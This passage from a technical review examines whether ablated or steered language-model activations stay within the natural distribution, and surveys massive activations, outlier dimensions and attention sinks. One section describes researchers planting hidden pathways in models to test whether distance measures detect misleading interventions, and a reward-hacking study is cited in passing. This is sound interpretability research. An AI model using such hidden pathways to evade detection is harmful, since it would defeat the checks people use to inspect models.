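| Local linear reconstruction error | min ‖v − Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ‖ over the k nearest neighbours, with Σⱼ wⱼ = 1 | nd + k²d | moves beyond the data in line with the neighbours |
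| Kernel density score | −log[(1/nhᵈ) Σᵢ exp(−‖v − xᵢ‖² / 2h²)] | nd | much the same as nearest-neighbour distance when h is small |
| Earth mover's distance | min Σᵢⱼ γᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − vⱼ‖ | m²d for the distances, and up to m³ to solve exactly | which activations are unusual |

The norm ratio and cosine similarity compare an activation with the one it replaced, so their natural baseline is the same comparison between activations from different inputs. This standard is lenient because an ablation passes if it changes an activation no more than swapping in another input's activation would, even if the change is in a direction in which natural activations never vary.

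### A check on stated confidence

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, report one of the few such checks in an applied study. They conclude that when Gemma 3 27B, a Google language model, states its confidence in an answer, it has already computed that confidence at the line break after the answer, before the prompt asks for it. Their evidence comes from steering the activation there (adding a vector to it), patching it and replacing it with a mean. Interventions at the next token, which served as a control, had little or no effect.

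To test whether these interventions had pushed the model off-distribution, they computed cosines and norm ratios between normal and altered activations in layer 25. For the baseline, they compared pairs of natural activations from 3,000 trials. About 90% of the norm ratios lay between 0.90 and 1.10 at the line break and between 0.90 and 1.11 at the next token. The corresponding ranges for cosines were 0.998 to 1.000 and 0.997 to 1.000.

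| Intervention | Cosine at the line break | Cosine at the next token | Norm ratios at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, scale 2 | 0.999 | 0.998 to 0.999 | 0.96 to 1.04 |
| Steering, scale 5 | 0.992 to 0.994 | 0.993 to 0.995 | 0.91 to 1.10 |
| Corrupted answer, before patching | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Mean ablation | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.995 to 0.999 |

The norm ratios fall within the natural range, though only just for the stronger steering. The cosines for the stronger steering all fall below the natural 5th percentile, although Kumaran and colleagues describe both measures as well within the natural range. A cosine of 0.992 corresponds to an angle of about 7.2 degrees, while 95% of natural pairs at the line break differ by no more than about 3.6 degrees.

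Their conclusion about confidence doesn't depend on the stronger steering, since steering at smaller scales also changed the stated confidence. The activations also moved about as far at the next token, with no comparable effect on confidence. This is good evidence against general disruption, but it doesn't rule out a disruption specific to the line break, because later layers may use the two positions differently.

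The narrow natural range also limits what cosine can detect. Let u = x/‖x‖ be an activation rescaled to length 1. The average cosine between two independent natural activations is ‖E[u]‖², because the average of u·u′ is E[u]·E[u′]. An average of 0.999 means that 99.9% of the squared length of these rescaled vectors is common to all trials. Everything that distinguishes one question from another is in the remaining 0.1%. A few extreme coordinates shared by every activation can produce this narrow range.

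Mean ablation will pass this test almost regardless of what it removes. The average cosine between a natural activation and the average direction is ‖E[u]‖, the square root of the average cosine between two natural activations. If natural pairs average 0.999, the mean scores about 0.9995, which is closer to the original than another natural activation, even though mean ablation has erased everything that differed between trials. The norm ratio also misses large changes in direction, because a change at right angles to the activation would have to reach 48% of its length before the ratio exceeded 1.11. Subtracting the natural mean before computing cosines removes what the activations share, so natural pairs then average close to zero and differences between them become visible.

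### Ordinary coordinates in an unusual combination

Z-scores show whether any single coordinate is extreme, but they also need a baseline. Among 768 normally distributed coordinates, an average of two lie more than three standard deviations from their means, so a researcher should compare the replaced activation's largest z-score with the largest one in each held-out activation. Z-scores can't show whether values that are ordinary individually rarely occur together.

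Suppose that an activation has two coordinates, each with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, and that their correlation is 0.96. An ablation replaces the second coordinate of (11, 11) with a 9 from another input, giving (11, 9). Both values are one standard deviation from the mean. The new vector's length is √202, or about 14.2, which is exactly the typical (root-mean-square) length. But natural activations almost never have a high first coordinate and a low second one. In two dimensions, with z₁ and z₂ for the z-scores and ρ for the correlation, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

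D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

For (11, 9), D² is (1 + 1.92 + 1) / 0.0784 = 50, so D is about 7.1. For the original (11, 11), D is about 1.0. If the coordinates follow a normal distribution, 95% of natural activations have D below 2.45. The cosine between the two vectors is 0.995, which is close to 1 but low for this example, where 95% of natural pairs have a cosine above 0.999.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) applies the same idea to the move itself. If an intervention adds c times a vector a, the length of the move is |c|√(aᵀS⁻¹a). This measures the move in standard deviations of that part of the activation, given the rest of it. In the example, the second coordinate moves by 2, which is two of its ordinary standard deviations. Given the first coordinate, however, the second has a standard deviation of only 0.28, so the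 move is about 7.1 standard deviations long.

The main difficulty is estimating S. If there are no more reference activations than coordinates, S has no inverse, and with only slightly more, its smallest variances come out far too small. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which mixes S with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

S_λ = (1 − λ)S + λ(tr S / d)I

Here λ lies between 0 and 1, and one can choose the value that best fits a separate sample of natural activations. Shrinkage makes the inverse stable by inflating the smallest variances. This also lowers the distance of an unnatural activation, which stands out most in the directions with those variances. With λ = 0.1, the distance of (11, 9) falls from 7.1 to 3.8.

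*In-Distribution Steering* instead uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, and measures distance only within these. This makes the calculation manageable, but the distance doesn't change if an activation moves entirely outside the chosen directions.

Even with a perfect covariance matrix, D² can hide a large departure along one direction when the activation has many dimensions. For a normally distributed vector of 768 numbers, D² averages 768 and has a standard deviation of about 39. A departure of five standard deviations along one direction adds 25 to D² on average, which is well within the natural spread. A researcher who knows which direction an ablation changes should therefore measure that direction separately.

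### Neighbours and whole samples

The nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about the shape of the cloud, but it depends on how densely the reference sample fills it. High-dimensional samples are sparse, so even natural activations have distant neighbours. Mean ablation can therefore again score as more natural than a real activation. In the earlier example, with a typical length of 10 and tr Σ = 10, the mean is about 3.2 from almost every natural activation, while natural activations are about 4.5 from each other. The mean has closer neighbours than a real activation does, so it is unusual only in having a very low percentile, and a check for high percentiles alone would miss it.

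Local PCA approximates a curved cloud of activations with planes. It fits a plane to each reference activation's neighbours (Pᵢ in the table projects onto this plane) and measures how far v lies from the nearest plane. Grant and colleagues keep enough directions to explain 95% of the variance among the neighbours. With 30 neighbours, a plane can have at most 29 or 30 dimensions in a space that may have thousands, so most of v's distance from the reference activation can remain. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) compared nearest-neighbour distance with local PCA at detecting misleading interventions, and their scores were never more than 0.02 apart in 32 comparisons across four language models.

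Local linear reconstruction approximates v with a weighted sum of its neighbours. Grant and colleagues describe the result as a convex combination, which would have to lie between the neighbours, but their formula only requires the weights to add up to 1, so some can be negative. For example, weights of −8 and 9 on the neighbours 1 and 2 reconstruct 10 exactly, although 10 is far from both. The kernel density score centres a bump of width h on every reference activation and adds up the bumps' heights at v. In high dimensions, the nearest bump usually dominates the sum.

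The earth mover's distance treats two samples as piles of earth and measures the smallest average distance the earth must move to turn one pile into the other. The number γᵢⱼ is the share of earth moved from xᵢ to vⱼ. Two natural samples never match exactly, so the distance between them is not zero. If one sample contains the values 0 and 2 and the other contains 1 and 3, the distance is 1, even if both came from the same source. Small samples in many dimensions match especially badly, so the comparison between natural samples must use the same number of activations as the comparison with ablated ones.

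### Three interventions compared with natural activations

Grant and colleagues used the earth mover's distance to examine three common interventions. The first, mean-difference patching, adds the difference between the means of two classes, as in their four-number example. They applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in 100 contexts at four token positions and averaged the distance over the layers. For the second, SAE reconstruction, they examined 2,000 reconstructions from layer 25 of the same model. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns a set of directions that represent a variable and swaps activations' values along those directions between two inputs. For DAS, they used 1,000 activations from another Llama-based model.

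As a baseline, Grant and colleagues measured how far the natural activations that each intervention was supposed to imitate were from other natural activations. All three interventions produced activations further from the natural ones than this baseline. This baseline makes the result convincing, since a difference in subject matter between the samples cannot explain it. They add that the result does not invalidate the methods or the conclusions researchers have drawn from them.

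They also tested whether distance predicts how well learned directions transfer to new classes, using a small artificial network that sorted vectors into classes. Each vector had two informative coordinates and 16 of pure noise. They trained DAS on four classes and tested the directions it had learned on four others. An exchange of a variable succeeded if the network gave the correct answer for the new value. Across 30 training runs, directions that had produced less natural activations in training transferred less well. The earth mover's distance accounted for 73% of the variation in success (R² = .73).

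The correlation is weaker evidence than the figure suggests. The 30 runs came from three training methods, two of which rewarded activations close to natural ones, so the correlation may reflect some other advantage of those methods. The slope was also modest. On the main artificial task, ordinary DAS had a distance of 0.032, compared with 0.007 for DAS trained only to stay close to natural activations. The fitted slope of −0.34 predicts a loss of less than one percentage point from that difference. The regression errors were also strongly skewed, so a few poor runs may have had a large influence.

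### Learned models of natural activations

A generative model of activations could replace these hand-made formulas. Luo and colleagues trained a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, on one billion residual-stream activations. During training, they mixed each natural activation z with random noise ε in varying proportions, (1 − t)z + tε, and the model learned to predict ε − z from the mixture. Its error should be larger on activations unlike those it trained on. Luo and colleagues suggest using this error to flag unusual activations, by analogy with earlier work on images, but they did not test this.

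The generative model captures much but not all of the natural distribution. For the smaller Llama model, the best version generated activations at a Fréchet distance of 0.53 from real ones, compared with 1.99 for SAE reconstructions and 0.22 for a second natural sample. For the larger Llama model, the distances were 5.93, 6.91 and 2.60. The generative model processes one token position at a time, so it cannot detect a mismatch between positions. Its training data excluded the first token of each text, so a high error at that position would be weak evidence of an unnatural activation. The longest training run took 5.6 days on one GPU.

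A mixture of factor analysers gives an explicit probability density instead. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, model the activations as K overlapping clouds:

p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x; μₖ, WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ)

Here πₖ is the share of activations in cloud k, μₖ is the cloud's centre, the columns of Wₖ are a few directions in which the cloud varies most, and Ψ holds the variance of the independent noise in each coordinate. N is the normal density. Each cloud therefore has its own Mahalanobis distance, and a point in the gap between two clouds gets a low density. They trained such models on 100 million activations each from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with up to 32,000 clouds and ten directions per cloud.

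Shafran and colleagues use these models to break activations into interpretable parts and to steer a model's output, but the same formula could score an ablated activation. The largest model for Llama has about 1.4 billion numbers in its centres and directions, so scoring takes much more computation than with a single covariance matrix. An activation with a high density is also not necessarily typical. In a normal distribution with 768 dimensions, the log-density at the centre, where almost no activations lie, is about 384 above that of a typical activation. Like the simpler measures, density scores therefore need to be compared with those of held-out activations, and a percentile near either end of the scale should count as unusual.

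### Why a typical activation can still do harm

An ablated activation that passes all these tests may still make the network compute in a way it never does naturally. Liu and Chen tested this by adding hidden pathways to GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. These pathways were inactive on every ordinary prompt in the experiment. They then turned the pathways off to determine which interventions had produced the intended answer only because of a planted pathway.

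Liu and Chen then tested whether distance from the natural activations could identify the misleading successes. They scored each measure by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen misleading success as more unnatural than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. When the models had to choose between "he" and "she", nearest-neighbour distance and local PCA scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which means the misleading activations were usually closer to natural ones than the genuine successes were. Neither measure exceeded 0.62 on any task, and the Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.28 to 0.82. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change decide the answer, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

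Distance measures also produce false positives. In a small artificial network, Liu and Chen set each measure's threshold to catch 90% of the harmful interventions. At those thresholds, the three distance measures also flagged 93% to 100% of the changes that had no effect on later computation.

Grant and colleagues propose combining distance with a behavioural test. Their algorithm isolates the part of an activation that lies outside the local plane, adds it to other natural activations and checks whether the output changes. In the artificial network, the algorithm reduced false alarms to 4.0%, but in the language models its score ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

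Liu and Chen planted the pathways themselves, so their results show that distance can miss such pathways, but not how often real models contain them. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on later neurons being outside their natural range. The local PCA residual was almost unrelated to how much an intervention relied on such neurons, with average rank correlations between −0.15 and 0.21, but so few interventions clearly relied on them that there was little to predict.

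## Outlier dimensions and massive activations

In many language models, a few extreme values account for almost all of the norm of certain activations. Setting them to zero can ruin a model even if they carry no information about the input. They also dominate cosine similarities, so both measures can hide a large change in the rest of the activation. There are two kinds of extreme values, which occur in different places.

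### Large at many tokens or huge at a few

An *outlier dimension* is a coordinate of the residual stream that is unusually large at many token positions. A *massive activation* is a single enormous value at one coordinate and one token. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares the two in Meta's LLaMA2 models.

| | Outlier dimension | Massive activation |
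|---|---|---|
| Criterion | magnitude above 6 at more than 6% of tokens and 25% of layers, in more than 90 of 100 texts | magnitude above 100 and about 1,000 times the median or more |
| Tokens | many, of all kinds | the first token; in some models also full stops, newlines or words such as "and" and "of" |
| Number in LLaMA2-7B | 10 coordinates | at most 4 values per text, in 2 coordinates |
| Number in LLaMA2-13B | 25 coordinates | 2 values per text, in 2 coordinates |

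In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occur at the first token and at the first full stop or newline. Across 100 texts, the two largest averaged 2,557 and −1,507, with standard deviations of 141 and 83. An activation of median size averaged 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3. In LLaMA2-13B, massive activations occur only at the first token, where they averaged −1,278 and −788 and varied by about 1%.

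Sun, Chen and colleagues found no massive activations in the outlier dimensions of either model. This follows partly from the definitions, because one or two tokens in a text of 4,096 are far fewer than 6%. But the definitions still allow a coordinate to be fairly large everywhere and enormous at the first token.

LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model that fills in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right, is harder to classify. Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026), in *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, found one coordinate that was up to five times as large as the next largest, at every token position. It is like an outlier dimension because it appears at every position, but it exceeds the other coordinates by a margin that resembles a massive activation's.

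Fixed thresholds also miss this pattern in small models, where it appears at lower values. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, 2026) therefore look for the largest coordinate at the token with the most extreme values. They compared three versions of Pythia-410m trained from different random seeds and found that the top three coordinates of each version were all different. Researchers therefore have to locate these coordinates separately in each model, even when models share a design.

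### How one early block produces them

Massive activations often arise in a single MLP block. Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, traced those of Llama-3-8B to the MLP block of layer 2. When they zeroed only the five rows of that block's two expanding matrices that contribute most, perplexity (defined below) on Wikipedia text rose from 5.75 to 105. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) also attributes massive activations to one MLP block, after which the residual stream carries them along.

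Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain how one block can produce such large numbers. The MLP blocks of Llama models have two expanding matrices:

m(x) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and SiLU is a smooth nonlinearity that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. In LLaMA2-7B, SiLU has little effect on the tokens that develop massive activations, so the block essentially multiplies pairs of weighted sums of x. For the few output coordinates k that become massive, a single direction s dominates the result:

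m(x)ₖ ≈ λₖ (s·x)²

The constant λₖ is very large, and s has length 1. These coordinates share nearly the same s, so they become massive together and in fixed proportions.

The square makes the block highly selective about the direction of x. LLaMA2-7B has 4,096 coordinates, so normalisation gives x a length of √4096 = 64 (ignoring the learned constants γ). The value of (s·x)² is therefore 64² = 4,096 when x points along s, compared with an average of 1 when x points in a random direction.

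The first token points close to s because it can attend only to itself. Each attention block therefore applies a fixed matrix to it, whatever the text, and the early blocks turn nearly any token towards s. Sun, Canziani and colleagues put every token in LLaMA2-7B's vocabulary in first position, and 31,887 of the 32,000 developed massive activations. The same tokens rarely did so in later positions. Full stops and newlines also point close to s because, in early heads, they attend mostly to themselves.

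Later blocks typically add only a hundredth to a thousandth as much to these coordinates, so the values stay nearly constant through the middle of the network. Near the end, one or more blocks cancel them by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign. In LLaMA2-7B, the values appear in layer 2, and the MLP block of layer 31 cancels them.

The details differ between models. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the normalisation before the MLP block also amplifies the first token in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. The effect does not require this type of MLP block. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter models with several block designs. The largest activation reached 3,818 with the Llama design and 637 in a model with only attention blocks, where it built up gradually.

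### From massive activations to attention sinks

An *attention sink* is a token that draws a large share of attention regardless of its content. Massive activations can turn a token into a sink because of the normalisation before each attention block. If the first token of LLaMA2-7B has the values 2,557 and −1,507 in two coordinates, and the other 4,094 have a root mean square of 0.5, the root mean square of the whole vector is 46.4. Dividing by 46.4 makes the two massive coordinates about 55 and −32, and the others typically 0.01 in size. This removes almost everything that distinguished this first token from another. Shi and colleagues confirmed this in Qwen3-4B, where the first token's direction was nearly the same for very different texts.

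An attention head gives each token a score of q·k/√d, where q is the query vector of the token that is reading, k is the key vector of the token being read, and d is the number of entries in each vector. Each token's attention weight is proportional to the exponential of its score. The first token's normalised vector is nearly constant, so its key is too, and in many heads the queries of ordinary tokens match this key better than any other. Sun, Chen and colleagues found slightly positive scores for tokens with massive activations and mostly negative scores for the rest. Because the weights are exponential, small differences in score are enough to give the first token most of the attention. For example, if it scores 1 and 100 other tokens score −5 each, it gets 80% of the attention.

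The head then adds a vector derived from the sink to the attending token's representation. This vector is also nearly constant, so Sun, Chen and colleagues describe massive activations as biases, meaning constants that the network adds regardless of the input.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, tested the link in LLaMA3-8B by removing the output of the first layer's MLP block at the first token only. Normally, 85% to 100% of the heads in the layers with sinks give that token at least 30% of their attention on average. After this ablation, no head in any layer did. The first token's vector normally becomes at least a hundred times as long as the others, but it stayed within twice their length.

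This ablation removed no information about the text. The first token was the same marker in every text, and nothing came before it, so its activations were identical in every run. The ablation still changed how heads throughout the network distributed their attention.

Sinks may also have causes other than massive activations. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with altered normalisation, the extreme values were far smaller but there were about as many sinks. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) found that massive activations appeared two layers before the sinks in GPT-2, one layer before them in Pythia and in the same layer in Llama. It also fixed the massive coordinates at zero or their median in every layer, and concluded that the causal link between massive activations and sinks depends on the architecture.

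### Four values set to zero

Sun, Chen and colleagues provide the clearest example of a collapse without lost information. They ran LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B up to the layer where massive activations first appear (layer 2 in the 7B model and layer 4 in the 13B model), replaced only those activations with either zeros or their means over 100 other texts, and let the rest of the model run normally. They measured perplexity on three collections of text and average accuracy on five question-answering tests. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

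| Model and replacement | WikiText perplexity | C4 perplexity | PG-19 perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| 7B, zeros | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| 7B, means | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| 13B, unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| 13B, zeros | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| 13B, means | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

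Zeroing at most four numbers destroyed the 7B model's performance. Random guessing would average about 40% on the five tests, since three offer two answers and two usually offer four. If Sun, Chen and colleagues had tried only zeros, they could have concluded that those numbers held knowledge essential to every task.

Lost information explains almost none of the damage from setting massive activations to zero, because setting them to their means deletes the same variation but does no damage. In LLaMA2-13B, zeros raised perplexity on WikiText from 4.88 to 5729, which increases the loss by about 7.1 nats per token. Means left perplexity unchanged to the precision reported, so deleting the variation can explain less than 0.1% of that increase.

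In the 7B model, massive activations also occur at the first full stop or newline, whose position varies between texts. Setting these activations to zero removes information about that position, while setting them to their mean preserves it. This loss of information could help explain why the 7B model collapses, but it cannot explain the collapse of the 13B model, whose massive activations occur only at the first token.

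Zero is an ordinary value for most activations but is far outside the usual range of massive activations. In the 7B model, it is about 18 standard deviations from the mean of each of the two largest activations, and in the 13B model it is 88 from one mean and 98 from the other. Zeroing them also stops normalisation from shrinking the other coordinates. In the example above, the root mean square falls from 46.4 to 0.5. The other 4,094 coordinates therefore reach the next block about 93 times larger than usual, and a token whose representation is normally the same in every text resembles an ordinary word.

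Sun, Chen and colleagues also zeroed the same number of activations of about median size, which did no harm. This control is weaker than it looks, because zeroing a value of 0.2 changes the activation far less than zeroing a value of 2,557. It shows that the massive values matter to the network, but only the comparison with means shows that their variation doesn't matter.

The same limitation applies to *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, by Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026). They lowered a small language model's accuracy from 63.5% to 26.0% by zeroing its four largest activations, while zeroing four random ones had almost no effect. They did find a possible reason for the damage, which is that large activations can keep neurons far from the thresholds at which their nonlinearities switch. Normally, 59% of the model's predictions stayed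 the same under small changes designed to mislead it, but only 2% did after the zeroing. The network may therefore become unstable without these values, even if they carry no information.

### The same test on seventeen models

In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on 18 models, 17 of which had massive activations. They began each text with the usual beginning-of-sequence token and used separate mean values for the first token and for all later tokens. The table gives perplexity on WikiText for ten of the models. Its last column shows the effect of replacing the activations with zeros, expressed as an increase in loss.

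| Model | Unchanged | Zeros | Means | Rise in loss with zeros (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 | 54.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 2.62 × 10⁷ | 4.99 | 15.5 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 | 7.8 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 | 7.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 | 6.90 | 3.2 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 | 2.3 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 | 0.07 |
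| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 | 0.01 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 | 0.005 |

The finding that setting massive activations to their means is harmless held up well. Only Gemma-3-4B's WikiText perplexity changed, from 6.88 to 6.90. The effect of setting them to zero ranged from almost no harm to total collapse. Sun, Chen and colleagues found infinite perplexity in LLaMA2-7B, but this was probably a numerical overflow, since Owen and colleagues obtained 8,977 for the same model.

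The results for Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B are evidence of spoofing even without the comparison to means. A model that ignored the text and gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, about 33,000 for Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B's perplexity with zeros was 26 million. Missing information can make a sensible model uncertain, but it does not explain why the model gives the correct token far less probability than uniform guessing would.

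Owen and colleagues could not find a reliable way to predict which models would be ruined by setting their massive activations to zero. Models whose massive activations rise quickly, stay constant and fall quickly tended to be damaged most, but Gemma-7B was ruined without fitting this pattern. Zeroing may do less damage in some models because they restore the values afterwards. In Falcon-2-11B, massive activations grow in several steps across the middle layers, but Owen and colleagues zeroed them only where they first appeared. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues similarly found that massive activations in Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B develop in more than one stage, and that ablating a single stage had only part of the effect. An ablation that does no harm may therefore have been incomplete.

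Omitting the opening marker caused comparable damage in some Gemma models. Without it, perplexity rose from 6.40 to 311 million in Gemma-7B and from 6.38 to 123 in Gemma-2-9B, and neither model developed massive activations. The marker is the same in every text, so omitting it again removed no information.

But replacing massive activations with their means is not always harmless. When Owen and colleagues omitted the marker in Gemma-3-12B, replacing them with zeros raised perplexity on C4 from 24.91 to 27.92, and replacing them with means raised it to 26.75. The rise in loss with means was about 60% as large as with zeros. The values may carry information. Alternatively, the means may have been unsuitable, because the experiment gave all later tokens the same mean even though Gemma-3-12B has massive activations at ordinary words as well as at the first token.

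### Whether outlier dimensions carry information

Research on outlier dimensions began with older models such as BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words. In *BERT Busters* (2021), Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues found two coordinates in BERT whose LayerNorm constants γ and β were far from those of the other coordinates in most layers. These two coordinates were abnormally large for up to 95% of tokens. The researchers set γ and β to zero for both coordinates in all 12 layers, which fixes the coordinates at zero in each layer's output. Changing these 48 numbers raised the loss from 2.30 to 4.53, while doing the same to random coordinates raised it only to 2.31.

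When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the two coordinates after training BERT to judge how similar two sentences are, its score fell by 44.1 points. When they disabled the coordinates before that training, its score was only 1.6 points below normal. BERT could learn the task without these coordinates but depended on them once it had learned with them. Neither result shows whether BERT depended on the coordinates' constant values or on how they varied.

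Zeroing outlier dimensions harms some models much more than others. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, studied the last layer of eight language models and found between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions in each. Zeroing them lowered the accuracy of next-token predictions from 49.9% to 32.2% in a Qwen model and from 43.0% to 34.3% in Pythia-12B, but by less than half a percentage point in OPT-13B and Gemma-9B. Zeroing random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

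In most of these models, the outlier dimensions favour common words. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the 36 outlier dimensions of Pythia-12B and zeroed the other 5,084, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of 50,000 texts. When they zeroed only the outlier dimensions, it predicted 11,116 different tokens, compared with 7,504 normally. Constant values in the outlier dimensions would be enough to favour common words everywhere, but many of these dimensions also varied with how common the predicted word was, so they carry some information about the context. Replacing them with their means would remove this variation but keep the constant preference for common words, which would show how much the variation matters.

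Some outlier dimensions carry a great deal of information about a task after a model has learned it. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) tested how well a threshold on one coordinate could replace a model's full classifier. For BERT on a question-answering task, the fifth-largest outlier dimension alone performed only 0.56% worse than the full classifier, while the largest performed 22.26% worse. Coordinates with higher variance generally did better. Replacing a coordinate that classifies well with its mean would delete information that the task needs, although the same information might also be stored elsewhere.

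The role of the extreme coordinate in LLaDA-8B is still unclear. Zeroing it lowered accuracy on the GSM8K math problems from 83% to 0% and made the model repeat a single word. Zeroing the largest coordinate of Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by only four points. Conzelmann and colleagues call LLaDA's coordinate an indispensable carrier of information, but they also compare it to a constant bias. Replacing the coordinate with its mean would help decide between these descriptions.

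### How two coordinates fix norms and cosines

Extreme coordinates also distort the measures used to detect unnatural activations. The first token of LLaMA2-7B, for example, has two massive coordinates, and the other 4,094 have a root mean square of 0.5. The two massive coordinates contribute 2557² + 1507², or about 8.81 million, to the token's squared length, while the others contribute 4,094 × 0.25, or about 1,024. The two therefore account for 99.99% of the squared length. The table shows the effect on the usual measures.

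| Change to the activation | Norm ratio | Cosine | Cosine without the two coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the other 4,094 with unrelated values of the same size | 1.0000 | 0.9999 | 0 |
| Reverse the sign of the other 4,094 | 1.0000 | 0.9998 | −1 |
| Set the other 4,094 to zero | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | undefined |
| Set the two massive coordinates to zero | 0.011 | 0.011 | 1 |

An ablation could erase everything specific to this token and still pass a check on norm and cosine. Leaving out the two coordinates would let the check detect that erasure, but it would then miss the ablation that ruined LLaMA2-7B, which would have a cosine of 1. Researchers should therefore report both measures with and without the extreme coordinates.

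Outlier dimensions have the same effect at ordinary tokens. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine between two activations u and v into a contribution from each coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

In two layers of the language model XLNet, one coordinate contributed more than 99% of the average cosine similarity between random tokens. A large constant coordinate like this pushes every cosine towards 1, while one that varies strongly can determine which tokens look similar. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed one coordinate in the eleventh layer of BERT and recomputed the cosines, the new values explained less than 5% of the variation in the old ones.

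Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed each coordinate separately in the last four layers of four models and measured how far the predictions changed. The coordinates that dominated the cosines were not the ones that changed the predictions most. *BERT Busters* reported large effects, by contrast, but it disabled its coordinates in every layer at once. A large cosine change in an outlier dimension may therefore have little effect on the output, while an important change in another dimension may barely alter the cosine.

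Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising each coordinate (replacing it with its z-score) before computing cosines or distances, so that all coordinates count about equally. After this step, the cosines agreed better with human judgments of how similar words are.

Standardising can go wrong if the natural sample mixes sink tokens with ordinary ones. Suppose a coordinate is 2,557 at the first token of a text and 0.2 at each of the other 99 tokens. Its mean over all 100 tokens is 25.8, and its standard deviation is 254. The natural value at the first token is then 9.9 standard deviations above the mean, while zero is only 0.1 below it, so the working model's activation looks extreme and the ruined model's looks normal. If the mean and standard deviation come from first tokens alone, zero is about 18 standard deviations from the mean.

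Researchers need separate natural samples for sink tokens, which are not always at the first position or easy to find by activation size. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) studied models that replace most of their attention layers with linear attention, which takes less compute. Sink tokens in these models ranked lower in activation magnitude, and the largest activation moved between tokens more often from one layer to the next. The study therefore identified sinks by the attention they received as well as by the size of their activations.

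The number of coordinates to leave out also differs between models. In a model with 51 million parameters, McClendon and colleagues found that zeroing the largest coordinate changed the token's root mean square by only about 5%. If that was a decrease, the coordinate made up about 10% of the squared length, and leaving it out would hardly change a cosine. Larger models that had trained for longer had a clear gap between a few extreme coordinates and the rest. Plotting each coordinate's share of the squared length shows whether a model has such a gap.

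## Averages over positions that include attention-sink tokens

The simplest form of mean ablation averages a component's output over all prompts and token positions, then writes that average at every position. If those positions include a sink token with massive activations, ordinary tokens receive part of an extreme value they never normally have, and the sink token loses most of that value, which is normally always present there. Replacing massive activations with their own mean does little harm in most models, but this average comes mostly from other tokens.

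### What happens to a value of 2,557

An early MLP block of LLaMA2-7B writes about 2,557 into one coordinate of the first token and about −1,507 into another, while the median magnitude is about 0.2. An average over n positions therefore contains about 2,557/n in the first of these coordinates, or 160 for 16 positions, 20 for 128 and 0.6 for 4,096. Mean ablation of the block adds this amount to every ordinary token and reduces the first token's value from 2,557 to the same amount.

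The effect on the next block depends on the rest of the vector. Suppose that the other 4,094 coordinates have a root mean square of 0.5 at every token. With 16 positions, the two extreme coordinates hold 160 and −94, and the root mean square of the whole vector is

√((160² + 94² + 4,094 × 0.5²) / 4,096) ≈ 2.94

RMSNorm divides every coordinate by this number. The table ignores RMSNorm's learned constants.

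| Token | Extreme coordinate | The same after RMSNorm | Typical size of the others after RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
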